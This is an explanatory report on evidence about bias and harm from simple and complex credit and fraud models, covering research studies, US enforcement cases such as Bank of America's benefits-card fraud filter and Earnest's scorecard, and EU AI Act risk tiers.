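Bias also seems to explain part of the disparity in lending to Black-owned firms. Automation raised lending to these firms more in places with more racial animus, based on six measures that included racist Google searches and housing segregation. The software that removed the disparity did routine work such as checking payroll documents, and it didn't need a model, simple or complex, to predict who would repay.

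Some automated lenders also approved many suspicious applications. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for signs such as unregistered businesses and several businesses at one home address, and found them concentrated in certain fintech lenders. According to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, 12% of all loans and 23% of fintech loans showed at least one such sign. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that fraud explained the racial differences between lenders. A lender with no money at stake has little reason to check applications carefully, whether it uses people or machines.

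### When staff can overrule the software

Most US mortgage lenders use software to assess applications. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to borrowers with small deposits, each provide a system that estimates risk and recommends whether to accept the application. The systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriters can overrule a recommendation either way.

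*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared these recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how much of this gap remains as the comparison narrows to more similar applicants.

| Comparison with white applicants | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
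|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points more refusals | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Same recommendation, credit score, debts, deposit and other recorded facts | 2 points | 1 point |

If every lender had followed the software, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, and higher debts relative to their incomes. This agrees with Blattner and Nelson's finding that much of the disadvantage is already in the credit file.

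Lenders also refused more people in every group than the software did, partly because many add stricter requirements of their own, called overlays. For example, the software might accept an applicant with a credit score of 610 while the lender requires 640. This rule is easy to understand and applies to everyone equally, but among people with the same software recommendation, it will refuse Black applicants more often because their scores are lower on average. Bhutta and colleagues note that overlays may be hard to justify when the government carries most of the credit risk.

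The last 2 points could come from biased staff or from facts missing from the data. The software, which is not given applicants' race, also turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with the same recorded facts, so it must have been responding to something else in their applications, such as low savings. Among the 100 largest lenders, the strictest with white applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. Bias therefore probably accounts for less than the full 2 points. A similar study of lending in the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

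Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that fintech lenders, whose borrowers never meet a loan officer, had smaller unexplained gaps than other mortgage lenders. In the Paycheck Protection Program, by contrast, automated lenders did much better. Mortgage lending is regulated unusually closely, and most lenders already consult the same few systems, so removing the loan officer changes less.

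### Random assignment of car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 140,000 car loan applications to human underwriters or an automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. If 100 of every 1,000 loans underwritten by people defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 underwritten by the system would.

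Fewer defaults are good for borrowers, but the machine also charged higher interest rates. The experiment measured success mainly by the lender's profit, and a borrower who would have repaid either way was worse off if the machine charged her more.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did worse as loans became riskier or more complicated, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also larger at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. For instance, an underwriter who wants to close a deal might round up an income that falls just short of a requirement.

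The experiment changed both the decision-maker and the method, so its result does not establish that complex models outperform simple ones. According to the supplement by Jansen and colleagues, human underwriters had guidelines that simplified how to value facts such as credit score and income when pricing a loan. Sasha Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, asked whether the machine's advantage came from better incentives or better processing of information. A strict scorecard that staff could not adjust would also have removed the incentive problem, but the experiment did not include one.

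### Staff who chase the wrong target

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) shows how incentives can produce bias without any prejudice. It studied a high-cost UK lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. Some examiners were more lenient than others, so whether a borderline applicant got a loan depended on which examiner they were assigned.

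Suppose strict examiners approve 50 of every 100 applicants and lenient ones approve 60. The ten extra people are the borderline cases. If the borderline immigrants are more profitable than the other borderline borrowers, examiners must have held immigrants to a higher standard. Comparing all approved borrowers would not reveal this, because the average includes many people whom every examiner would approve.

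Examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by the lender's long-run profit, but not when judged by the short-run measure that the lender used to evaluate its examiners. For example, a borderline loan to either an immigrant or someone else might earn £50 by the time of the examiner's review, but over several years the immigrant's business might be worth £300 and the other borrower's £150. An examiner who cares only about the review will treat them alike, and the lender will lose good customers.

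Dobbie and colleagues then calculated that the lender would have raised profit and eliminated the bias if it had used machine learning to predict long-run profit and approved applicants on that basis. The lender did not use this rule, so the result is a simulation based on a field study. Changing the target matters at least as much as changing the method, since a model trained to predict the short-run measure could reproduce the examiners' bias. The researchers' test for bias also uses the lender's profit, and a high-cost lender can profit from someone who keeps borrowing because she can't get out of debt.

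### How lenders set prices

Automation can reduce bias in loan approvals but leave it in interest rates. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) tested this on US mortgages. The method relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac taking on the default risk of the loans they buy and charging lenders a standard price for it. Two borrowers in the same risk category therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk, so any difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

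Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at fintech and other lenders. On FHA loans, it was smaller at fintech lenders for loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated the gap at 0.079 percentage points for home purchases, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan, and 0.036 points for refinancing.

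Software that never meets a borrower can still charge minorities more. The researchers suggest that it may charge more where there is little competition, or to people who are less likely to shop around. Adair Morse calls this "algorithmic strategic pricing" in Mortgage Professional America's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds*, which covers an early version of the study. That version estimated that the price gaps made home-purchase loans to minorities 11% to 17% more profitable.

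This explanation is an inference, because the researchers observed rates, not the lenders' pricing software. But it describes a harm that a transparent risk model would not prevent. A lender could estimate default risk with a readable scorecard and then add a quarter of a point to the rate for anyone who arrived without a competing quote, and an auditor who examined only the scorecard would miss the markup.

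The size of the gap is disputed. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained interest rate differences of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or about $20 and $40 a year on a $200,000 loan. They also found upfront fees about $40 and $80 higher, respectively. Fees matter because some borrowers pay more at the start in return for a lower rate.

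The evidence on approvals is weaker than the evidence on price gaps. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, and that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. Bhutta and colleagues object that the estimate of the approval gap does not account for credit scores and other important information that lenders use. Their own estimate, which includes this information, is far smaller.

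### Loan officers who can see the model's reasons

Several recent experiments study lending decisions that combine human judgment with algorithms. For *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment that gave loan evaluators an algorithm's recommendations and varied whether the evaluators could also see the main factors behind each one.

Lu describes the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Evaluators who saw its reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. They caught cases where the reasons seemed to contradict one another or did not fit the applicant. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals.

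Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. An evaluator who overrules it 40 times and is right 30 times corrects 30 mistakes and adds 10, leaving 80. One who overrules it 200 times and is right 60 times corrects 60 mistakes but adds 140, leaving 180.

In the Financial Conduct Authority's online experiment, people who saw more of the algorithm's reasoning were less likely to challenge its faults. Loan evaluators may have responded differently because they handle many applications and can tell when a reason doesn't fit, while members of the public see a rule and check whether the lender followed it. If so, transparency helps consumers most when explanations go to trained employees with the authority to change the decision.

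Two other studies suggest when such an employee is worth having. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined a fintech company that lends to small businesses and has loan officers make the final decision. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, such as impressions that are hard to put in a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

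None of these experiments required the algorithm to be simple. The evaluators used a short list of reasons, which a lender can produce for a complex model with a well-chosen explanation tool.

### The missing comparison

The clearest test of whether simple models cause less harm would randomly assign applicants to a scorecard or a complex model and keep the staff, prices, notices and appeals the same. No published study of consumer lending appears to have done this. The studies above mostly replace people with machines or give people a new tool.

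*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) measures how much a large car finance company gained by introducing automated credit scoring. Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, in roughly equal parts from screening out high-risk borrowers and from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. The company would have missed the second gain if it had used the score only to refuse people.

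The closest comparison to swapping only the model is Ant International's randomised fraud-detection test of XGBoost, an older neural network and a large transformer. Compared with XGBoost, the chargeback rate was 13% lower with the older network and 28% lower with the transformer. However, the models did not all use the same data. The transformer processes full payment histories, whereas boosted trees such as XGBoost need a table, so an engineer must first reduce each history to summary figures, such as the number of payments in the past hour.

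To see which data mattered, Han and colleagues removed parts of the transformer's input and retested it on past payments.

| Data available to the transformer | Share of frauds in the riskiest 0.5% of payments |
|---|---|
| Payment histories, ordinary table and links between users | 10.1% |
| Payment histories only | 4.3% |
| Ordinary table and links between users | 1.8% |
| Ordinary table only | 0.3% |

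Ranking payments at random would place 0.5% of the frauds in this group, so the transformer was no better than chance at picking out the riskiest payments when it had only the ordinary table. The figures vary a lot between runs, and the first could easily be three points higher or lower. Even so, much of the advantage seems to come from the histories. A simple model with better summaries of those histories might close some of the gap, but the live test did not try one.

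Credit has no equivalent, although lenders outside the United States have used complex models. Nubank reports in *Your Spending Needs Attention* that it deployed its transformers to more than 100 million users, but its published comparison with LightGBM uses past records.

*PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, tracked how models performed on new loan applications. It began with logistic regression, XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network, and found that every type became less accurate if the lender did not update it. According to the study, lenders often leave a model unchanged for nearly a year. An applicant may therefore be better off with a regularly updated model, simple or complex, than with a rarely updated scorecard, though the study measured predictions, not harm to borrowers.

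A large lender could run the missing test by comparing defaults under a scorecard and boosted trees. If 5% of borrowers approved by the scorecard defaulted, compared with 4.5% of those approved by boosted trees, the lender would need about 28,000 approved loans under each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The defaults would take a year or so to appear.

Random assignment would also help identify wrongful refusals, which past records usually hide. The lender could score every applicant with both the scorecard and the trees, then randomly choose which model's decision to follow. About half of the applicants whom only one model approved would get loans, and their repayments would show which model's refusals were mistaken. The lender would learn nothing about applicants whom both models refused, but its choice of model wouldn't affect them.

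## Enforcement cases: what went wrong in deployed systems

Regulators can demand evidence that researchers rarely see, such as board presentations, staff messages and call-centre figures. When they conclude that a company broke the law, they often publish their findings. These documents describe harm to real customers, but companies usually settle without admitting the findings, and regulators investigate only the problems they learn about. The five US cases below involve tools ranging from a filter with three conditions to a credit card model that New York's regulator called complex.

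### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. Thieves took money from some of these cards. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank must investigate reports of unauthorised transactions in good faith, normally within 10 business days. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with the bank, staff could compare the location of the transaction with the customer's address, check cash machine footage or contact the customer.

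Theft reports surged in the summer of 2020, and many were false. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, criminals who had fraudulently obtained benefits were also reporting made-up thefts to get more money. On 28 September 2020 the bank began running every report through a new automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank denied the claim without further investigation and froze the customer's account. The CFPB called the indicators a "simple set of flags" but did not publish them.

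This was a rule-based filter, among the simplest tools a bank can use. Bank of America treated a match as conclusive, though a bank could use the same three indicators to choose which reports its staff should examine first. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of each account, and called this "unmanageable" given the volume.

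By 8 June 2021 the bank had used the filter alone to decide the claims of over 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB counted about 188,000 denied claims from people it considered wrongly treated. At an hour per claim, about 130 full-time staff could have reviewed them in the 36 weeks the bank used the filter. The real workload would have been larger, because staff would also have had to review the false claims.

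Customers with frozen accounts could not withdraw their benefits, and the bank would not accept new payments. They went without the money for weeks and sometimes months. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

The bank also applied the filter to past claims. It took back refunds on more than 11,000 claims in California, although it had told those customers that it had investigated and paid their claims. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

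The CFPB did not say how many of the filter's denials were correct, so nobody can calculate the filter's error rate from the order. In the earlier fraud example, most of the stopped payments were legitimate because fraud was rare. False claims were common here, so the filter may have been right much more often, but the CFPB still found that the bank had wrongly denied tens of thousands of Californians.

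The number of genuine victims remains in dispute. In June 2026, Bank of America argued that new evidence of benefits fraud made it impossible to try customers' claims as a class action (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). On 18 August, the court refused to decide the main claims in the bank's favour without a trial, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Altshuler Berzon, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*). The classes include more than 100,000 Californians.

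### The same filter with two routes of appeal

The bank changed what happened to flagged customers while it kept using the filter.

| Period | What the bank did with a flagged claim | What happened to the account | How a Californian regained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September to 3 October 2020 | Denied it | Frozen | Generally through the state agency |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | Denied it | Usable by mistake, then mostly frozen around 17 December | Generally through the state agency, once frozen |
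| 3 December 2020 to 17 March 2021 | Denied it | Frozen | Generally through the state agency |
| 18 March to 8 June 2021 | Denied it | Blocked | By proving her identity to the bank |

At first, Californians might not have known that the bank had frozen their accounts, because its letters denied their claims without mentioning the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent another letter several days after the freeze, though some people never got one. Customers spent hours a day on the phone, and the bank's agents told some of them that the state had ordered the freeze.

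To get her account back, she generally had to prove her identity to California's Employment Development Department, which paid the benefits. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or roughly 960 calls per employee per working day. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. If every call had a 1% chance of success, she would have needed 69 calls for an even chance of getting through. These figures are from just before the bank introduced the filter, and the CFPB gave none for later months.

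The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not warn it about the freezes. The bank made an exception only for customers whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

From 18 March 2021 the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts. A blocked card was also unusable, but the bank would release it once the customer verified her identity. If she had $900 left on her card and had reported the theft of $600, she could quickly regain access to the $900, but the bank would still deny her claim for the $600 because the filter had not changed.

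The order therefore describes one rule under two appeal routes, but the CFPB gave no harm rate for either period. Its finding that the freezes in California were unfair covers only the months before the change, while its finding that the bank failed to investigate claims covers both periods. Even with harm rates, the comparison would be imperfect because the number of claims and the delays at the state agency may also have changed.

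The bank probably has the data for this comparison. The CFPB ordered it to identify each wrongly treated customer and compensate them for the harm caused while their account was frozen or blocked, which should require the start and end dates of each restriction.

The settlement did not ban the filter, but it barred the bank from denying these claims or freezing these accounts based on an automated filter alone, and required it to let Californians prove their identity at a branch. A federal judge's earlier *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) went further and barred the bank from considering the filter's results at all when resolving Californians' claims. Using a deep model in the same way would probably have broken the same law, since the Act requires an investigation no matter how accurate the bank's tool is.

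The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Bank of America $225 million in total, and the CFPB expected customers to receive hundreds of millions more. Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the Comptroller's office has since ended its order.

Like Bank of America, U.S. Bank froze customers' unemployment cards. According to Banking Dive, it did so in the summer of 2020 and made customers verify their identities to regain access. It defended the freeze as an anti-fraud measure after a 40-fold rise in the benefits it had to distribute. In 2023, the CFPB ordered it to pay $20.7 million.

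### Whole accounts frozen at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo used human review, which the Bank of America filter seems to have lacked, but still froze the accounts of more than a million customers. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Wells Fargo describes its practice from at least 2011 to October 2016. An automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account, along with the customer's other accounts.

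Suppose a Wells Fargo customer with $3,000 in her current account and $2,000 in savings paid in a suspicious cheque for $400. The bank's usual practice would have locked all $5,400, although it could have held only the $400 until it had checked the cheque. Customers went without their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. Wells Fargo provided over $160 million in compensation, or about $160 per customer.

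The bank later switched to holding single deposits where that was enough to prevent further fraud. The number of people who lost access to their rent money therefore depended on how the bank responded when the system flagged an account, and the bank could have changed its response at any time without changing the system.

The CFPB did not say what kind of model the bank used, or how carefully employees checked its alerts. The order describes people working with a machine, but the CFPB's press release blamed a "faulty automated filter" and left out the employees, so a reader could easily count this as a case of a machine acting alone. The CFPB has since terminated the order, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo*.

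The same order includes a clearer example of harm from a simple calculation. Wells Fargo used formulas to decide whether to offer struggling mortgage borrowers easier terms. From at least 2011 to April 2018, an error in the formulas overstated lawyers' fees, so the bank sometimes did not offer easier terms to borrowers who qualified. The bank discovered the problem in late 2013, wrongly concluded that no borrower had been harmed, and tried to correct the figure. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked.

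The error affected about 3,200 mortgage accounts, and some borrowers lost their homes. The bank provided about $77 million, or roughly $24,000 per account. Anyone with access to the formulas and the true fees could have found the mistake, but this did not protect borrowers during the four years when the bank believed it had dealt with the problem.

### Wrong dates in Equifax's credit scores

The bank errors above came from rules and decisions, but Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, harmed people by feeding the wrong data into scoring models that were working normally. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) with Equifax, the company put test code into a live server on 17 March 2022. The server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out facts such as how long ago a consumer had paid late. Equifax corrected the error on 8 April.

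The two-flag scorecard shows how this could lower a score. Suppose the missed-payment flag covers the past six months, and an applicant missed a payment in May 2021. On 1 April 2022 the missed payment is almost 11 months old, so the flag should be off. If the server used a fixed date of 1 August 2021, the missed payment would appear less than three months old and the flag would turn on. Her score would fall by 23 points, and her estimated default risk would rise from 4.7% to 10.0%. The CFPB did not disclose the actual date.

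Equifax calculated that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have received worse credit terms as a result. Equifax also sold the incorrect data to lenders and other firms, which may have used it in their own models. Any model using this data, whether a FICO scorecard or a neural network, would have received the same wrong dates.

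An affected applicant would have had great difficulty finding the mistake, because it was in a calculation made from her credit file and the file itself could be entirely correct. Most people in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment noticed false data, but this applicant would have found none in her report. Her refusal notice might have given late payments as the reason, which would have seemed plausible because she had once paid late.

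Equifax also mishandled disputes over errors in its files. It often accepted the lender's or debt collector's reply, even when it had evidence that the lender or collector was unreliable. In some letters, it stated both that a disputed item was accurate and that it had deleted the item. It told about 250,000 people that an investigation was continuing when it had finished. Another coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files, and Equifax did not finish removing the copies until at least November.

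Two states reached settlements over the false scores. New York's $725,000 settlement covered 76,000 people, according to *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Pennsylvania's covered up to 51,000, and Equifax paid $470,000 to the state treasury and $15,000 in costs (NewtownPANow, 2024). Each settlement came to less than $10 per person affected.

### The complex model behind Apple Card

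The Apple Card case tests whether a more complex model behaved worse. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman approved applicants and set their credit limits. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference.

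The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which tested whether women and men with similar credit records received different results. Their outcomes were similar, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, could also identify the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the Department.

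Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records because, for example, only one spouse's name might be on the mortgage. This explains the gaps within couples, but the regression can miss gaps between men and women that arise the same way. Suppose a lender offers a $10,000 limit to people with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else, and 80% of men but 60% of women have one. Men would get an average limit of $9,000 and women $8,000. The regression would find no difference, because it would compare women only with men who have the same mortgage status. The Department warned that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination.

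The Department criticised how Goldman dealt with customers and concluded that the bank seemed unprepared for its "complex underwriting model" to produce surprising results. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, and Goldman made customers wait six months to appeal. After the complaints drew attention, Goldman dropped the waiting period and raised the limits of two women whose husbands had complained publicly.

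Goldman and Apple also started a programme in June 2020 that gave some refused applicants a list of steps, such as paying down card debt, and promised approval to those who completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. A lender that uses a complex model can therefore offer recourse if it honours the steps it sets.

The harm to customers is more clearly documented after they had the card. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) with Goldman covers Goldman's handling of billing disputes. Goldman's contract with Apple allowed Apple to seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready", but that there were no significant obstacles to launching.

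Goldman then failed to send a required acknowledgement or decision on time for about 167,000 billing disputes. It held customers responsible for tens of thousands of transactions they said they had not made, without reasonably investigating their claims. It also reported hundreds of people to credit bureaus over amounts they were still disputing, so a billing mistake could lower the credit scores that other lenders see.

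The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million in compensation and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty, according to the Bureau's *Apple Inc* page. The orders also covered misleading information about interest-free instalments. None of the violations concerned the model that set credit limits.

### Earnest's scorecard and refusal rules

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes the company's first model for refinancing student loans as a scorecard. People had chosen its variables and weights by hand because they thought these would predict default. The office nevertheless presented the settlement as a case about artificial intelligence, referring to "AI underwriting models" in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies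 the allegations.

One variable in the scorecard was the default rate of borrowers who had attended the applicant's school. Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and perfect payment record, but 3% of borrowers from the first graduate's school default and 12% from the second's. The scorecard would give the second graduate a lower score because of other people's missed payments. The Attorney General alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest used the variable until September 2017.

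Rudin's argument for readable models applies here because a reviewer could see the variable in the scorecard and question it. But the office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but its compliance officer never received any.

Earnest also used what the settlement calls knockout rules, which are fixed conditions for automatic refusal. Until June 2023 it refused anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. It applied this rule before applicants had submitted a full application, without considering whether they could repay. The office alleges that the rule risked discriminating by national origin.

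Staff discretion added to the problems. Until 2018 underwriters could overrule the model's recommendation and price, despite a written policy that required approval from a senior credit officer or a committee. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the model recommended a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances received different decisions.

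The company's refusal notices were also unreliable. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out variables the models used, such as the school's default rate. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant refused largely because of her school might have been told that her debts were too high, and tried to pay them down without improving her chances.

Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce one, an employee who could not see how the lending model had reached its result had to work out why it had refused the applicant. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to documenting harm from opacity. The office did not say what type of model was involved or how many applicants received a wrong reason.

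Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year for unfair outcomes and keep an inventory of them. The testing and inventory requirements apply to its scorecards as well as its machine learning models, because the settlement's definition of an AI model includes any algorithm Earnest uses to make automated lending decisions.

### Comparing the five cases

The table sets out what the regulators found or alleged. "Not stated" means that their findings do not cover the point.

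| | Bank of America | Wells Fargo | Equifax | Apple Card | Earnest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | Rule-based filter | Not stated | Several scores, including FICO | Complex credit model, type not stated | Hand-built scorecard, later models and fixed rules |
| Input error | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong date in score calculations | None reported in credit decisions | No false data reported, but the scorecard used school default rates |
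| Human review | None for flagged claims | Employees reviewed alerts | Not stated | Inadequate for many disputes | Staff overruled the model without clear rules |
| Notice | Letters omitted the freeze | Not stated | Contradictory dispute letters | Late or missing dispute letters | Some wrong or vague refusal reasons |
| Appeal | State agency, then the bank from March 2021 | Not stated | Unreliable dispute process | Six-month wait over limits, dropped in 2019 | Not stated |
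| People affected | Over 100,000 cardholders | Over 1 million customers | Over 600,000 with scores at least 10 points too low | About 167,000 late or unanswered disputes | Not stated |
| Money | $225 million in fines, plus compensation | Over $160 million in compensation for freezes | About $1.2 million in the two state settlements | $89.8 million | $2.5 million |

The cases show that simple tools can do serious harm, but not that they do more harm than complex ones. Only Bank of America and Earnest clearly used simple tools to make the harmful decisions, and Wells Fargo's system could have been simple or complex. The amounts of money are not comparable measures of harm, because they mix fines with compensation and some of the orders covered other violations.

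The row on people affected needs similar care. A bank that freezes a million accounts for two weeks and a bureau that lowers 600,000 scores for three weeks have affected similar numbers of people. But nearly everyone with a frozen account would have noticed, while most people with a lower score probably did not apply for credit in those three weeks.

### What enforcement records leave out

The number of enforcement cases against each type of model depends partly on how many companies use it and how easily regulators discover harm. Suppose lenders run 900 simple models and 100 complex ones, and 10% of each type seriously harm customers. If regulators discover 30% of the harmful simple models and 10% of the harmful complex ones, they will bring 27 cases against simple models and one against a complex model. If complex models were three times as likely as simple ones to cause serious harm, regulators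 would still bring 27 cases against simple models and only three against complex ones.

Scorecards and fixed rules are older and more common, so they should appear more often in enforcement cases even if they are no more dangerous. Enforcement also takes years. Earnest stopped using the school variable nearly eight years before its settlement, and Wells Fargo changed its freezing practice six years before its order. Regulators have had little time to act on large transformers such as the one Ant International tested in 2026, so the absence of cases against them is weak evidence that they are safe.

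Some harms are also easier to notice than others. Someone who can't buy food with her benefits card will complain. A borrower who pays an extra 0.05 percentage points on a $200,000 mortgage loses about $100 a year and can't tell that she would have paid less under another model. The Apple Card complaints arose because married couples could compare their limits, which strangers can't do. The wider price gap that Fuster and colleagues found with a random forest would be very unlikely to produce such complaints.

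The law also affects what regulators look for. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate disputed transactions, and other laws set deadlines for letters or require lenders to give reasons. No similar rule requires a fraud model to have a low rate of false alarms. A company can face a large case for sending letters late, but may never face one for using an inaccurate model if it follows every procedure. Deployment failures are therefore more likely than inaccurate models to appear in the enforcement record, whatever share of the total harm they cause.

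Routine inspections avoid part of this problem because regulators do not wait for complaints. New York's Department of Financial Services regularly examines the lending of all state-chartered banks. In the year before its Apple Card report, the department found problems including poor fair lending training, weak checks on outside companies and too much staff discretion over loans. These are also deployment failures, but examiners can spot poor training more easily than a subtle fault in a model.

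Politics also affects the enforcement record. According to NewsNation's *Trump’s CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees*, the Bureau dropped nearly two dozen orders against banks and lenders under President Trump. In September 2025 it ended the Apple and U.S. Bank orders years early and waived any alleged noncompliance. Ending an order releases a company from its remaining duties, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. If regulators open fewer cases in the coming years, the record will shrink even if lenders cause as much harm as before.

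Comparisons within a case avoid many of these problems. Bank of America used one filter with two routes of appeal, so the type of model can't explain any difference between the routes in how long honest customers lost access to their money. Wells Fargo could have limited the harm from a flagged cheque by holding only that cheque. These comparisons support the view that deployment matters a great deal, but they can't show how much the model matters, because none of the companies swapped a simple model for a complex one under the same procedures.

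### Evidence of harm from complex models

Evidence of any harm that regulators missed from opaque models might appear outside enforcement cases. The clearest example in US consumer lending is the racial approval gap that an independent monitor found at Upstart. The monitor worked under a private agreement, so it did not rule on whether Upstart had broken the law.

The Upstart reports are evidence that complex models can cause harm too, but they do not show that complexity was the cause. Scorecards can also produce large gaps, and a lender using either type of model could have chosen accuracy over a smaller gap, as Upstart did.

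Harm from wrong explanations would be harder to find. An examiner can check a scorecard's refusal notices against the applicants' points, but a complex model has no such points. A lender that bought one of the unreliable explanation tools in Blattner and Spiess's tests could send misleading notices for years without its staff or customers realizing it.

The Earnest case suggests how a regulator might uncover notices that give the wrong reasons for a refusal. Investigators found the faulty notices by examining the drop-down menu and what employees did when it lacked the right reason, so they did not have to rely on applicants to spot the errors. For a complex model, a regulator could use one of Blattner and Spiess's tests to check, on a sample of refused applications, whether improving the facts named in each notice lowers the predicted risk. This requires access to the model and the stored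 applications, but no one has to understand the model's internal workings.

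## How regulators draw risk tiers

Regulators open enforcement cases after a company has harmed its customers. With risk tiers, they try to act earlier by deciding in advance which systems need strict checks. A system's tier usually depends on two tests, one of its use and one of its technique. If the technique test comes first, a system can be excluded before anyone considers whether it could lock people out of their bank accounts.

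### Credit scoring in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to classify a system. To be classed as high-risk, it must first be an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its intended purpose must then match one on a list of high-risk uses, which includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score.

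Once a system passes the first test, its complexity doesn't affect its tier. A small tree ensemble and a large transformer that both score loan applicants belong to the same tier. Human review doesn't lower the tier either, because the draft classifies a system by its purpose. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Credit scoring doesn't qualify for the exemption because a credit score is a profile of someone's finances.

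The European Commission applies the credit entry not only to lenders but also to bureaus that sell scores to others, and to scores that decide access to housing, electricity or a phone contract. It excludes systems used only for services it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and holiday loans, but the provider must prove that a system has no other use. It also excludes systems that assess only companies, even if the owner personally backs the loan.

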